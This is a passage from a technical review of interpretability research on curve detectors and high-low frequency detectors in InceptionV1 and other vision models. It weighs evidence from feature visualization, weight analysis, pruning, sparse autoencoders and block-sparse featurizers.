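The sample deliberately contained far more strong activations than the network normally produces. To see how the unit normally behaves, the researchers took the proportion of each label within each activation interval and applied it to the distribution of activations over ImageNet. The evidence for the curve hypothesis then looked much weaker. Strong activations were too rare to see on the graph, and most of the images that activated the unit did so weakly. Most of the curves also appeared to be in images that did not activate the unit or barely activated it.

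Labeling errors could explain part of this. The unit doesn't activate in 89% of cases. If Cammarata had wrongly labeled just 1% of those as curves, the mistakes would make up almost 1% of all cases and could easily outnumber the real curves that activate the unit strongly. The researchers therefore didn't report recall, the share of all curves that the unit detects.

They argued that frequency was the wrong measure anyway, because a neuron that barely fires has little effect on the rest of the network. Instead they weighted each activation x by its probability p(x) and plotted x · p(x), which is that activation's contribution to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 50 in 10% of cases and 1,000 in 0.5%. The weak activations are 20 times as common, but both groups contribute 5 to the average.

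For an exponential distribution the effect of the weighting is easy to calculate. If the average activation among active cases is μ, then the share of active cases above a threshold t is e^(−t/μ), while the share of the expected value that comes from above t is

(1 + t/μ) · e^(−t/μ)

At three times the average, these shares are 5% and 20%, so strong activations count for more under the weighting but don't dominate.

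On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They also consider the measure conservative, since some later steps, such as max pooling, pass on only the largest value in a neighborhood and so favor strong activations further. The measure is sensible because later neurons receive the activation multiplied by a weight, but 45% is a lot to explain as error. The figure is compatible with a pure curve detector, but also with a unit whose other responses are spread across many things, so the purity claim is the least secure of the four.

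### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test the family claim, the researchers rotated photographs that excited each of the ten neurons. Each neuron's response followed a rough bell curve centered on its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. This is strong evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

The evidence that the ten curve detectors together cover every orientation is weaker, and the claim is only roughly true of the neurons themselves. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, but these are unevenly spaced. When the researchers plotted all the responses around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They explain the gaps by pointing to other neurons, called double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill them. Gorton later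 found additional curve features with sparse autoencoders.

Drawings allowed finer control. The researchers varied the orientation and curvature of the curves and plotted the responses as a heatmap. The best of these simple drawings raised a neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and had much the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's feature visualization. The neurons also responded similarly when the shapes were filled in or colored, which supports the generality claim.

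The active region of the heatmap is roughly triangular because a neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. An arc of length L on a circle of radius r turns through L/r radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through 57 degrees if the radius is 60 pixels, but 115 degrees if it is 30. The tighter arc contains more orientations, so it is more likely to include the neuron's preferred orientation. A full circle contains every orientation. A straight edge, which is a curve with infinite radius, partly excites a neuron within a narrow range of orientations.

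To test whether the neurons respond to any shape that runs in the right direction, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line was aligned with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both were, which is when the angle most resembles the curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in several steps, and the strongest response increased with each step. So the neurons also respond to angles, but they respond more the closer the shape is to a curve. Angles were the only alternative shape the researchers examined in this way.

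The heatmaps also show thin wisps running through the active region, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature alters a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The researchers describe the neurons as fragile and saw the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor neurons of conv2d1. They had varied only two properties of a simple drawing, and they suspected that changes to individual pixels could disrupt the responses more. The generality claim therefore holds for the broad pattern of responses, but not for every small change to a curve.

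### How the weights detect a curve

Neurons that respond to curves appear in four consecutive layers. In conv2d2, some respond to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii, which the researchers believe helps later detectors tolerate different radii. Others respond to a line with shorter perpendicular lines sticking out of it. The curve detectors in mixed3a are more general, but like those in conv2d2 they have an "echo", a weaker response to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

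In mixed4a, curves begin to merge into objects. Neuron 406 of that layer responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so the researchers prefer to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions rather than for upward-facing curves. They regard this as a judgment call that shows how interpretation can be subjective.

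The main inputs to the ten neurons are the early curve detectors and the line detectors of mixed3a. The connection from an early curve detector to one of the ten is a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve, and the surrounding weights are slightly negative or close to zero. In effect, the later neuron responds to smaller curves tangent to the arc at each point along it. If the orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side where the two curves are better aligned. If the orientations are opposite, the weights are negative all along the arc.

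A simplified calculation shows why the inhibition matters. Suppose each early detector outputs 1 for its own curve, 0.2 for the opposite curve (the echo) and 0.5 for a straight line, and the later neuron adds the output of the matching early detector and subtracts the output of the opposite one.

| Stimulus | Matching early detector | Opposite early detector | Difference | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
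| Preferred curve | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opposite curve | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With only positive weights, the later neuron would keep the echo and also respond to the line. Negative weights remove both responses. This would explain why the echoes disappear in mixed3b and why unit 379's most negative values come from curves at the wrong orientation. But the experiments with drawings show that the real neurons don't fully cancel the response to straight lines.

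This account covers the largest weights. The researchers saw no sign that the many smaller ones make the neurons fire for anything else, but they checked by eye and could have missed the combined effect of many small weights.

### Combing

The ten neurons respond slightly more if short lines meet the curve at right angles, on the inside or the outside, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers call this combing, and it has no agreed explanation. It appears in the feature visualizations and in curve detectors from many networks, including ones trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Line detectors show it too. When the researchers used attribution to trace curves in photographs, combing left stray perpendicular lines in the output. They never compared this tracing method in detail with conventional ones, which they expected to do better.

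*Curve Detectors* offers three possible explanations for combing, the detectors' response to lines perpendicular to a curve. Many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help later neurons use curve detectors to find fur. Or the detectors might respond more strongly when there is more contrast, and perpendicular lines differ from a curve more than a plain background does.

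The last explanation is that combing is a side effect of how the network suppresses repeated textures. A curve detector should respond to a single strong line and not to one of many parallel stripes, so parallel lines next to the curve should reduce the detector's response. The network could achieve this indirectly, because edge detectors in conv2d1 are excited by lines at their own orientation and inhibited by perpendicular ones. If p is the strength of the lines perpendicular to the curve and q is the strength of those parallel to it, an edge detector beside the curve that prefers the perpendicular direction would output about max(0, p − q). If a curve detector gives this output a positive weight, parallel lines will reduce its response, but only until the output reaches zero. A direct negative weight on the parallel lines would have no such limit. As a side effect of the indirect method,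 perpendicular lines would excite the curve detector.

The group did not clearly favor any of these explanations. Combing is a minor effect, but it bears on the purity claim. The ten neurons do slightly more than detect curves if later neurons use information from the perpendicular lines to find fur or wheels, but not if combing is only a side effect.

### Writing the detectors by hand

To test whether they understood the circuit, the researchers tried to write their own. Olah described the attempt in 2020 as a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers. A small Python program set the weights, starting with simple edge detectors and ending with curve detectors. The network has around 50,000 parameters, but nobody had to choose each one separately, because the neurons in a family are approximately rotated copies of one another. This reduced the amount they had to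 work out by a factor of about 50.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the natural and artificial curve detectors on drawn curves and reported that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. The resemblance is meaningful because Olah avoided looking at the original network while he wrote the first version of the artificial neurons. If he had copied the weights or adjusted his own until the responses matched, he could have reproduced the behavior without understanding it.

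Drawn curves are a lenient test, however, because they vary only the properties that the researchers set out to reproduce. The hand-written network works in grayscale and lacks the original's robustness to colors and textures. A stricter test is to put the artificial neurons into InceptionV1 and see whether it can still classify photographs. *Curve Circuits* includes a preliminary experiment of this kind. *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, a post about a funder's call for research proposals, calls this experiment the most exciting part of the Circuits thread. According to the post, setting the outputs of the curve neurons to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing the neurons with the hand-written version recovered half of that loss.

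The same post gives two reasons this result is hard to interpret. The sample was small enough that the recovery could be noise, though the post's author doubts that all of it was. The baseline is also a problem, because a network that has learned to rely on certain neurons may perform badly when they are suddenly silenced, perhaps much worse than if it had been trained without them. Even a crude substitute that reproduced only some general statistics of the neurons' outputs might then recover half of the lost performance. Including such a substitute for comparison would have made the experiment more informative.

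The post also argues that the researchers could have made the task easier. They kept to InceptionV1's own architecture and set individual weights, when any efficient function of the earlier neurons would have served nearly as well. They could also have improved their version by studying where it differed from the original, though it would then have been harder to tell understanding from copying. A replacement that performed as well as the original would be much stronger evidence than one that recovered half of the loss, and the post recommends building one as a first project for newcomers to the field. It adds that curve detectors may be one of the easiest circuits to replace, and that a random neuron could be much harder.

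In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah later said that curve detectors hold up to "extremely rigorous investigation", and cited the hand-written circuit as the furthest such tests had gone. This fairly describes the range of tests, but the hand-written circuit shows only that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce neurons that respond to curves in a similar way. Whether the mechanism accounts for everything the original neurons contribute to the network is still open, and the one experiment that tested this recovered only half of what was missing.

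### Circuits found by pruning

A circuit diagram leaves most of the weights out, and until someone removes them, nobody knows how much they matter. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, raise this objection to the diagrams in the Circuits thread and offer a way to deal with it. Their method gives every kernel (the grid of weights between one input channel and one output channel) a score for its importance to a chosen neuron, removes the kernels with the lowest scores, and compares the neuron's activations before and after. The score they settled on is the average over positions of

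|a · ∂f/∂a|

where a is the kernel's output at one position and ∂f/∂a is the effect that a small change in this output has on the neuron's activation f. This extends the idea of attribution to connections several layers back. No retraining follows the pruning, so whatever remains was already present in the network.

They tested the method on 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet and Inception, comparing activations on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They then pruned the circuits of 896 neurons in AlexNet and in a second copy trained to keep its weights small and sparse. In the sparse copy, every neuron's activations still correlated above 0.99 with the originals after half of the relevant kernels were removed. With heavier pruning, some neurons could still be approximated with only 0.1% of their kernels (13 out of 12,864 in one case), while others deteriorated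 quickly. A diagram with few connections can therefore be accurate, but this has to be checked for each neuron.

In the experiment most relevant to curves, Hamblin and colleagues studied neuron 53 in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, which appears to detect concentric circles. They drew 90-degree arcs of different sizes and orientations, chose one that the neuron responded to strongly, and kept only the kernels that mattered for its response to that arc. The pruned circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. A second circuit, pruned for an arc at a different orientation, behaved the same way. The two circuits shared fewer than a tenth of their kernels. The circle detector therefore seems to have separate parts for different orientations, each of which works over a range of sizes.

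They also tried right-angled corners, which inhibited the neuron at every size and orientation. The inhibition again came from separate circuits for different orientations. Weak excitation might have been expected, because a corner shares its end directions with an arc of the same size, and the ten neurons in mixed3b did respond weakly to angles. One possible reason for the difference is that rejecting squares matters more for a circle detector than rejecting corners does for a curve detector.

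These results agree with the account of InceptionV1 that larger shapes are assembled from parts with particular orientations and that inhibition helps to exclude similar shapes. They are valuable because a different group obtained them with a method that selects the weights automatically. But Hamblin and colleagues analyzed one neuron in another network, not the ten curve neurons, so it remains unknown how many of the small weights in the original curve circuit could be removed without changing what the neurons do.

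### Curve detectors elsewhere

Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully, and show examples from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks differ considerably in design, so the resemblance is unlikely to be an accident of one architecture. However, the researchers acknowledge that they had not yet compared networks thoroughly enough to be confident that the detectors are the same feature. Two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things. For stronger evidence, they would need to characterize the neurons in each network as they did in InceptionV1, then show that similar weights connect those neurons to similar inputs. They planned a separate publication comparing curve detectors across networks.

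Animals also have cells that respond to curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* cites their discovery in the visual cortex as a reason why curve detectors in a network are not very surprising. Some of the best-known recordings come from V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, where Pasupathy and Connor measured the responses of 109 neurons in two macaques in 2001. Oleskiw et al. (2014) used these recordings to test whether a relatively simple model, the SRF model, could account for the cells' preferences for particular contours, and found that it missed important features of the data. The Circuits researchers also see weak evidence of a possible parallel to combing in a macaque V4 neuron. When another team searched for the neuron's preferred stimulus by a process similar to feature visualization, one of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines protruding from it.

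The brain and InceptionV1 can respond to similar curves without detecting them in the same way. Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) studied human curve perception using an after-effect: looking at one wavy line for a while changes the apparent shape of a slightly different one. The effect dropped sharply when they broke the first line into segments of a particular length and spacing. Their simulations reproduced this drop only when they assumed that the brain multiplies the signals from the parts of a curve, whereas InceptionV1 adds them.

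The difference between adding and multiplying inputs is clearest when part of a curve is missing. Suppose a curve has three parts, a, b and c, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. If one part is missing, the sum is still 2, but the product is 0. A ReLU can bring the sum closer to the product, since max(0, a + b + c − 2) is 1 when all three parts are present and 0 otherwise. A network that adds its inputs can therefore require every part of a curve if its bias is negative enough. The ten neurons in mixed3b do not require every part, since a single straight edge at the right orientation partially excites them.

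## Curve detectors re-examined with newer methods

The ten curve neurons in mixed3b leave gaps in the circle of orientations. The Circuits researchers explained the gaps partly by pointing to double curve neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations. This explanation treats the neuron as the unit of description, which later researchers have questioned. In 2024 Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for curve features among directions that combine many neurons. In 2026 Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argued in *Structuring Sparsity* that all of these detectors, both neurons and directions, are pieces of one continuous feature. These views differ on how many curve detectors the network has, and on whether there is a definite number.

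### Directions that fill the gaps

With superposition, a network can represent a curve orientation as a direction that combines several neurons, without a neuron dedicated to it. Gorton used SAEs to look for such directions. The SAE for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch, which contains all ten curve neurons, and had 768 features for the branch's 96 neurons.

Some of these features were curve detectors that match no single neuron and respond to orientations in the gaps. Fel and colleagues later drew curves at every orientation and plotted the responses of neurons and SAE features around a circle. They report that the SAE features fill most of the gaps. The network therefore represented most of these orientations without having dedicated neurons for them.

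Gorton's SAE split neuron 359 in mixed3b, a double curve neuron, into three features. Two of them each respond to curves at one of the neuron's two orientations, and the third is a double curve feature that responds to both. The double curve feature shrank as the sparsity penalty rose, which suggests that neuron 359 mostly combines two ordinary curve features rather than detecting a shape that contains both curves.

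The double feature's decline at higher penalties is only tentative evidence that the neuron usually fires for one curve or the other. A higher penalty should favor the double feature on images that contain both curves. Suppose the two curve features have perpendicular directions of length 1. For an image with both curves, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the SAE uses the two single features, but only √2 ≈ 1.41 if it uses one feature that points halfway between them. The decline could have another explanation, however, because a high penalty also suppresses weak or rare features of every kind.

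The paper appeared at a conference workshop, and Gorton calls it a very early report. Its examples show that such features exist, but not how many there are or how often double curve neurons split so neatly. The restriction to one branch is also a weakness, because an SAE trained on one branch misses any part of a feature that lies in the others.

### Why a sparse autoencoder cuts a circle into slices

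A curve's orientation θ varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so the simplest way to represent it is as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). This takes two dimensions, although θ is a single number. No single SAE feature can represent the circle, because each feature is one direction with a strength of zero or more.

Four features, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. A curve at 45 degrees is the point (0.71, 0.71), so the SAE needs two of the features, each with strength 0.71, for a total strength of 1.41. If the dictionary has a fifth feature pointing at 45 degrees, that feature alone is enough, with strength 1. The sparsity penalty therefore rewards a dedicated feature for 45 degrees, then one for 22.5 degrees, and so on as long as the dictionary has room.

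An SAE that may use only one feature per curve can similarly reduce its error by adding directions. With ten evenly spaced directions, the worst case is a curve 18 degrees from the nearest one, and the reconstruction misses sin²(18°), or about 10%, of the squared length of the curve's activation vector. With twenty directions, the worst case is 9 degrees and the loss is about 2%. Fel and colleagues conclude that the long series of curve features is a predictable result of the method. On this account, a larger dictionary would have produced more "missing" curve detectors from the same network.

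Slicing is one of several possible outcomes. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, by an overlapping group at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes SAEs trained on artificial data containing known shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips. Depending on how many features an SAE could use at once, it either gave each spot on a shape its own feature or covered the whole shape with a few shared features, like the four above. In between, features covered overlapping regions of different sizes, and the group found this intermediate pattern in real networks. In all three patterns, a single SAE feature describes the shape only partially, and what it covers depends on the SAE's settings as well as the network.

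### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues change the unit from a direction to a block, which is a small set of directions that switch on and off together. They call the resulting method a block-sparse featurizer (BSF). It approximates a list of neuron values x as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

where the sum runs over the few active blocks. D_g contains the b directions of block g, and z_g contains b numbers, one for each direction. In the version they applied to InceptionV1, the directions in a block are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The method projects x onto every block, keeps the k blocks in which the projection is longest, and sets the rest to zero. Training only has to minimize the reconstruction error, since the limit of k blocks already enforces sparsity. The numbers in z_g can be negative, so a block can reach every side of a circle.

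Each active block provides two pieces of information. The length of z_g gives the strength of the feature, much as an SAE does, and the position of z_g inside the block tells which variety of the feature is present. For a point on the circle the length is

√(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1

at every orientation, so the same block stays active all the way around. A single direction can't do this, since its response to the circle is cos(θ − θ_j), which is negative for half of all orientations. Counting blocks instead of directions also removes the incentive to slice, because a curve at 45 degrees uses one block, just like a curve at 0 degrees.

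The researchers first tested BSFs on artificial data with 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres, with four features active in each example. On average, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the feature it matched, depending on the version of the method. An ordinary SAE recovered about 53%, even though the comparison let it combine as many of its best-fitting features as the shape had dimensions. The data came from the same kind of model that BSFs assume, so this result shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

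For InceptionV1, the paper used blocks of 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its values traced a closed loop as the curve rotated through a full turn. The paper calls this loop a curve manifold and argues that the neurons and the SAE features are both fractured views of it. Nick Cammarata, who labeled the images for the 2020 study, co-wrote the paper.

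### Ten detectors from four numbers

A small example shows how a continuous feature can look like ten separate ones. Let the network represent a curve's orientation by four numbers:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

As the curve makes a full turn, the first pair goes around its circle once and the second pair goes around its own twice. These are the first and second harmonics, where harmonic ω repeats ω times per full turn.

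Now place ten detectors 36 degrees apart. The detector that prefers orientation θ_j has the weights (cos θ_j, sin θ_j, cos 2θ_j, sin 2θ_j) and a bias of −1.12. By the formula for the cosine of a difference, its output is

r_j = max(0, cos(θ − θ_j) + cos 2(θ − θ_j) − 1.12)

This is a bump centered on θ_j that reaches zero where the next detector peaks.

| Curve's orientation | Four coordinates | Detector at 0° | Detector at 36° | Other eight |
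|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 18° | (0.95, 0.31, 0.81, 0.59) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50, 0.50, 0.87) | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 36° | (0.81, 0.59, 0.31, 0.95) | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |

Someone who records only the ten detectors sees ten neurons, each with its own orientation, and as one stops firing the next one starts. The Circuits researchers found this pattern when they rotated photographs. But the number ten is arbitrary. Twelve or twenty detectors could use the same four coordinates, and the preferred orientations could all shift by 10 degrees without changing what the network represents.

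In this example, the second harmonic also makes it easier for the network to tell neighboring orientations apart. With only the first pair of coordinates, a detector's input for a curve 36 degrees off its preferred orientation is still 81% of the maximum, but adding the second pair lowers it to 56%. Chris Olah had suggested something similar in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. Nearby points on a continuous feature are almost parallel, so a network that needs to distinguish them may bend the feature through more dimensions than its basic shape requires. He warned that researchers who find a clean circle in the first few dimensions might wrongly dismiss the rest as noise.

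### What the harmonics show

To find out which harmonics the real block contains, Fel and colleagues wrote its contribution m(θ) as a sum

m(θ) = c + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

where c, a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers. The share of the variance that belongs to harmonic ω is |a_ω|² + |b_ω|² divided by the total of this quantity over all harmonics. The first three harmonics had 59%, 18% and 12%, which makes 89% together.

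Any repeating response is a sum of harmonics, so finding some variance in the higher ones proves little. As a control, the researchers kept only the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total size, and passed the result through the same block. The table shows the results, with a simple calculation in the last column for comparison.

| Harmonic | Network's raw response | Block's contribution | Control with noise | Bump-shaped detectors (calculated) |
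|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 43% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 30% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 7% |

The second and third harmonics exceed the noise control by factors of 470 and 314, which convincingly rules out random noise. This is not a demanding test, however, because random noise spreads its variance over about 900 frequencies, while any neuron whose response changes smoothly as a curve rotates concentrates its variance in the lowest few. Both harmonics are even larger in the network's raw response, so the BSF did not create them.

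A more relevant comparison is with a set of separate, bump-shaped detectors. *Curve Detectors* describes the response of each of the ten neurons as a Gaussian-like bump around its preferred orientation. If a detector's response is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ (in radians), the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to

e^(−ω²σ²)

The preferred orientation doesn't appear in this formula, so the shares are the same for any number of identical detectors, however they are spaced. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the shares are 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% (last column of the table). These are close to the shares for the network's raw response, and the width of the bump is the only number chosen to fit. The higher harmonics are real, but they are also expected from the overlapping detectors that the Circuits researchers had already described, so they don't show that the detectors belong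 to a single feature.

Comparing how compact the descriptions are doesn't settle the matter either. The three harmonics that hold 89% of the block's variance take six dimensions, two each, compared with ten neurons. In DINOv3, a newer vision model trained without labels, the researchers found that blocks of two to four dimensions generally needed fewer bits to describe the activations than single directions did, but they don't report this calculation for InceptionV1. They also rotated the test curves without measuring how the loop changes with radius. The 2020 experiments showed that the neurons respond to a wider range of orientations when a curve is tighter, so the full feature may be a surface, with orientation along one dimension and curvature along another.

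### Neurons that repeat at 180 degrees

Fel and colleagues explain an older observation, that the responses of certain families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. They write that these neurons draw on the second harmonic. The coordinate cos 2θ equals 1 at both 0 and 180 degrees, so a detector that uses only this coordinate responds equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. The response of a detector that uses only the third harmonic repeats every 120 degrees.

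The newer work credits the older observation to *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which says that some features repeat at 180 degrees because of symmetry. That observation was not quite about curve neurons. A line detector repeats because a line looks the same after half a turn, whereas the article's ten curve detectors span a full 360-degree rotation. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post by Fel, Kowal and Byun about the same newer work, attributes the observation to the 2020 overview of early vision instead.

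The echo, the weaker response to upside-down curves in the curve detectors of conv2d2 and mixed3a, is a better match. A detector that computes 0.4 cos θ + 0.6 cos 2θ has the value 1 for its preferred curve and 0.2 for the opposite curve, so it has a main response and an echo. If the two weights are equal, the value for the opposite curve is zero. The ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes, so on this account they would combine the two harmonics so that the opposite response cancels, as negative weights do in the explanation from 2020. The two explanations are compatible. Splitting each neuron's measured tuning curve into harmonics would test the newer one by showing whether the early detectors have proportionally more of the second harmonic.

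### Curve detectors in vision transformers

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, but most recent vision models are transformers, which cut an image into square patches and repeatedly exchange information among them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) surveys the features in three such models. The researchers trained SAEs on every layer and had people annotate about 6,600 of the resulting features. In the second layer of one model, which was trained on labeled images, they found curve features that each respond consistently to a particular angle and together cover all angles.

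The finding extends curve detection to a very different architecture, but there is less evidence than for InceptionV1, mainly tuning curves for the angle. The survey also gives a reason to expect differences, because features in the earliest layers of these transformers tend to depend on how the image is divided into patches. For example, a detector for L-shaped corners fires when the corner is well aligned with the grid of patches but not when the same corner is split between several of them. It is an open question whether the transformer's curve features have this limitation. If they do, they are much less general than the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose neurons compute the same function at every position.

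The transformer's curve detectors in the survey are SAE features. Both the researchers and 16 volunteers from outside the field rated SAE features as more interpretable than the models' neurons. Two architectures therefore represent the orientation of curves, but nobody has shown that individual neurons do so in the transformer. The transformer's separate detectors could also be a product of the method, because an SAE tends to cut a continuous feature into slices.

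### Ten features or one

The results allow two readings. The ten neurons may be real features but an incomplete set, with other, separate curve detectors sharing neurons. Or they may be samples of one continuous feature, each at a different orientation. Both readings are consistent with the main conclusion of 2020, that curves cause these neurons to fire, but they differ on whether the ten particular orientations are significant.

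There is some reason to treat the individual neurons as units. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a role in the computation that other directions in the same space lack. A BSF can't detect this role because it depends only on the space that a block spans, not on the choice of axes within it. The hand-written network in *Curve Circuits* also used individual curve neurons as its parts, and those neurons behaved much like the originals when tested on drawn curves. The manifold describes the joint activity of the neurons in a layer and doesn't exist before them as something to copy, although Fel and colleagues write that neurons "read from" one.

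Olah suggests in *Circuits Updates* that any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but that continuity is a reason to prefer the single feature. His example is a network that represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. The features Gorton found in the gaps between curve neurons are evidence of such continuity, since they show that the network also represents orientations at which no curve neuron peaks.

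The block itself is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten separate detectors span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block can hold all of them. The method also favors grouping them, because neighboring detectors often fire together and a block counts the same toward sparsity however many of its directions are in use. The experiments on artificial data did not test for this mistake, since the researchers chose the active features in each example independently. A useful control would include separate features that often occur together and check whether a BSF merges them into one block.

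Other experiments could distinguish between the readings more directly. One is to train SAEs with increasingly large dictionaries. The number of curve detectors should level off if the network has a fixed set of separate curve features, but keep rising if the feature is continuous. Another is to retrain the network from a new random initialization and check whether the same ten orientations return. There is little reason to expect the same ones if they are only samples of a continuous feature.

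Interventions would show what the rest of the network uses. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular features in language models doing modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. When they moved a model's internal state along the circle, its answer changed as they predicted. Fel and colleagues describe the earlier part of their paper, which includes the analysis of curves, as "purely statistical". They then intervened on blocks in an image generator, where different positions in a "pretzel" block produced different pretzels. For InceptionV1, someone could silence one curve neuron, then remove an equally wide slice of orientations between two neurons, and compare how much each change disrupts the circle and spiral detectors in later layers. Similar damage would suggest that the ten orientations are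 arbitrary, while much greater damage from silencing the neuron would favor treating it as a separate feature.

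## High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and smooth or blurred texture on the other. The Circuits researchers named them high-low frequency detectors. Nobody in the group had predicted this family, and Olah and colleagues write in "Zoom In" that the neurons initially confused them. The family is therefore a useful test of the group's methods, which would reveal little about the rest of a network if they worked only on features that people could guess in advance.

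### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. For smoothly varying stripes, the brightness at position x is

L(x) = ½ + ½ cos(2πfx)

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. The wavelength, 1/f, is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe. Any patch of an image is a mixture of such waves. Fur, feathers and printed text contain strong high frequencies, while a clear sky contains mostly low ones.

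Blurring removes high frequencies. If a badly focused lens averages each pixel over a strip eight pixels wide, stripes with a wavelength of 8 pixels become uniform gray, but stripes with a wavelength of 80 pixels keep 98% of their contrast. When a camera focuses on a nearby object, the background blurs, so the frequency often changes sharply at the object's outline, even where the average brightness and color stay the same. A filter that compares the average brightness of the two sides would miss such an outline.

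### What the fifteen neurons respond to

The 2021 article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* starts with feature visualizations, which show a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. For unit 136, the researchers also optimized a batch of images to differ from one another, and all of them kept the contrast in frequency. Other patterns appeared along the boundary, but they think these probably lie outside the area that affects the neuron.

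Many of the photographs that most excite unit 136 show a textured object in sharp focus against a blurred background. Examples include the latticework of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. The unit also responds to the text of a watermark, and to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. The researchers conclude that these neurons respond to a change in frequency whether or not an object ends there, and so are not boundary detectors.

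To test this with controlled stimuli, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees.

Olah and colleagues wrote that all seven of their arguments for curve detectors could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors. The 2021 article presents five of them: feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic stimuli, the incoming weights and how later layers use the output. It doesn't report rotating real photographs or writing the circuit by hand. Its dataset examples are only those that activate the neurons most strongly, whereas the researchers sampled the whole range of activations for curve neuron 379. There is good evidence that a contrast in frequency makes these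 neurons fire, but less evidence that they respond only to that.

### How the weights compare two textures

The network could produce these orientations in at least two ways. It could use neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, giving them opposite weights on the two sides. Detectors for different angles should then all use the same earlier neurons in different positions. Or it could combine conv2d2 neurons that already respond to texture boundaries at matching angles, in which case detectors for different angles should rely on different neurons.

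The weights support the account in which the inputs are directionless. Most of the conv2d2 neurons connected to unit 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The same two groups supply the other high-low frequency detectors, with the pattern of weights rotated. One group responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones.

To check that the two groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns. Let W_k(i, j, c) be the weight from conv2d2 neuron c to detector k at the offset (i, j). The approximation is

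W_k(i, j, c) ≈ H_k(i, j) · h_c + L_k(i, j) · l_c

The lists h and l record how much each conv2d2 neuron belongs to each group, and all the detectors share them. The grids H_k and L_k give each group's effect on detector k at each position. The numbers in h and l can't be negative, but those in the grids can, because a group may excite a detector on one side and inhibit it on the other. For six detectors with 3×3 grids and 192 input neurons, this replaces 10,368 weights with 492 numbers.

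One list describes a high-frequency factor and the other a low-frequency factor. The researchers confirmed this with drawings of a single texture. Both factors responded to the texture's frequency and hardly at all to its orientation. The grids for the two factors were nearly mirror images, so low frequencies inhibit a detector where high frequencies excite it.

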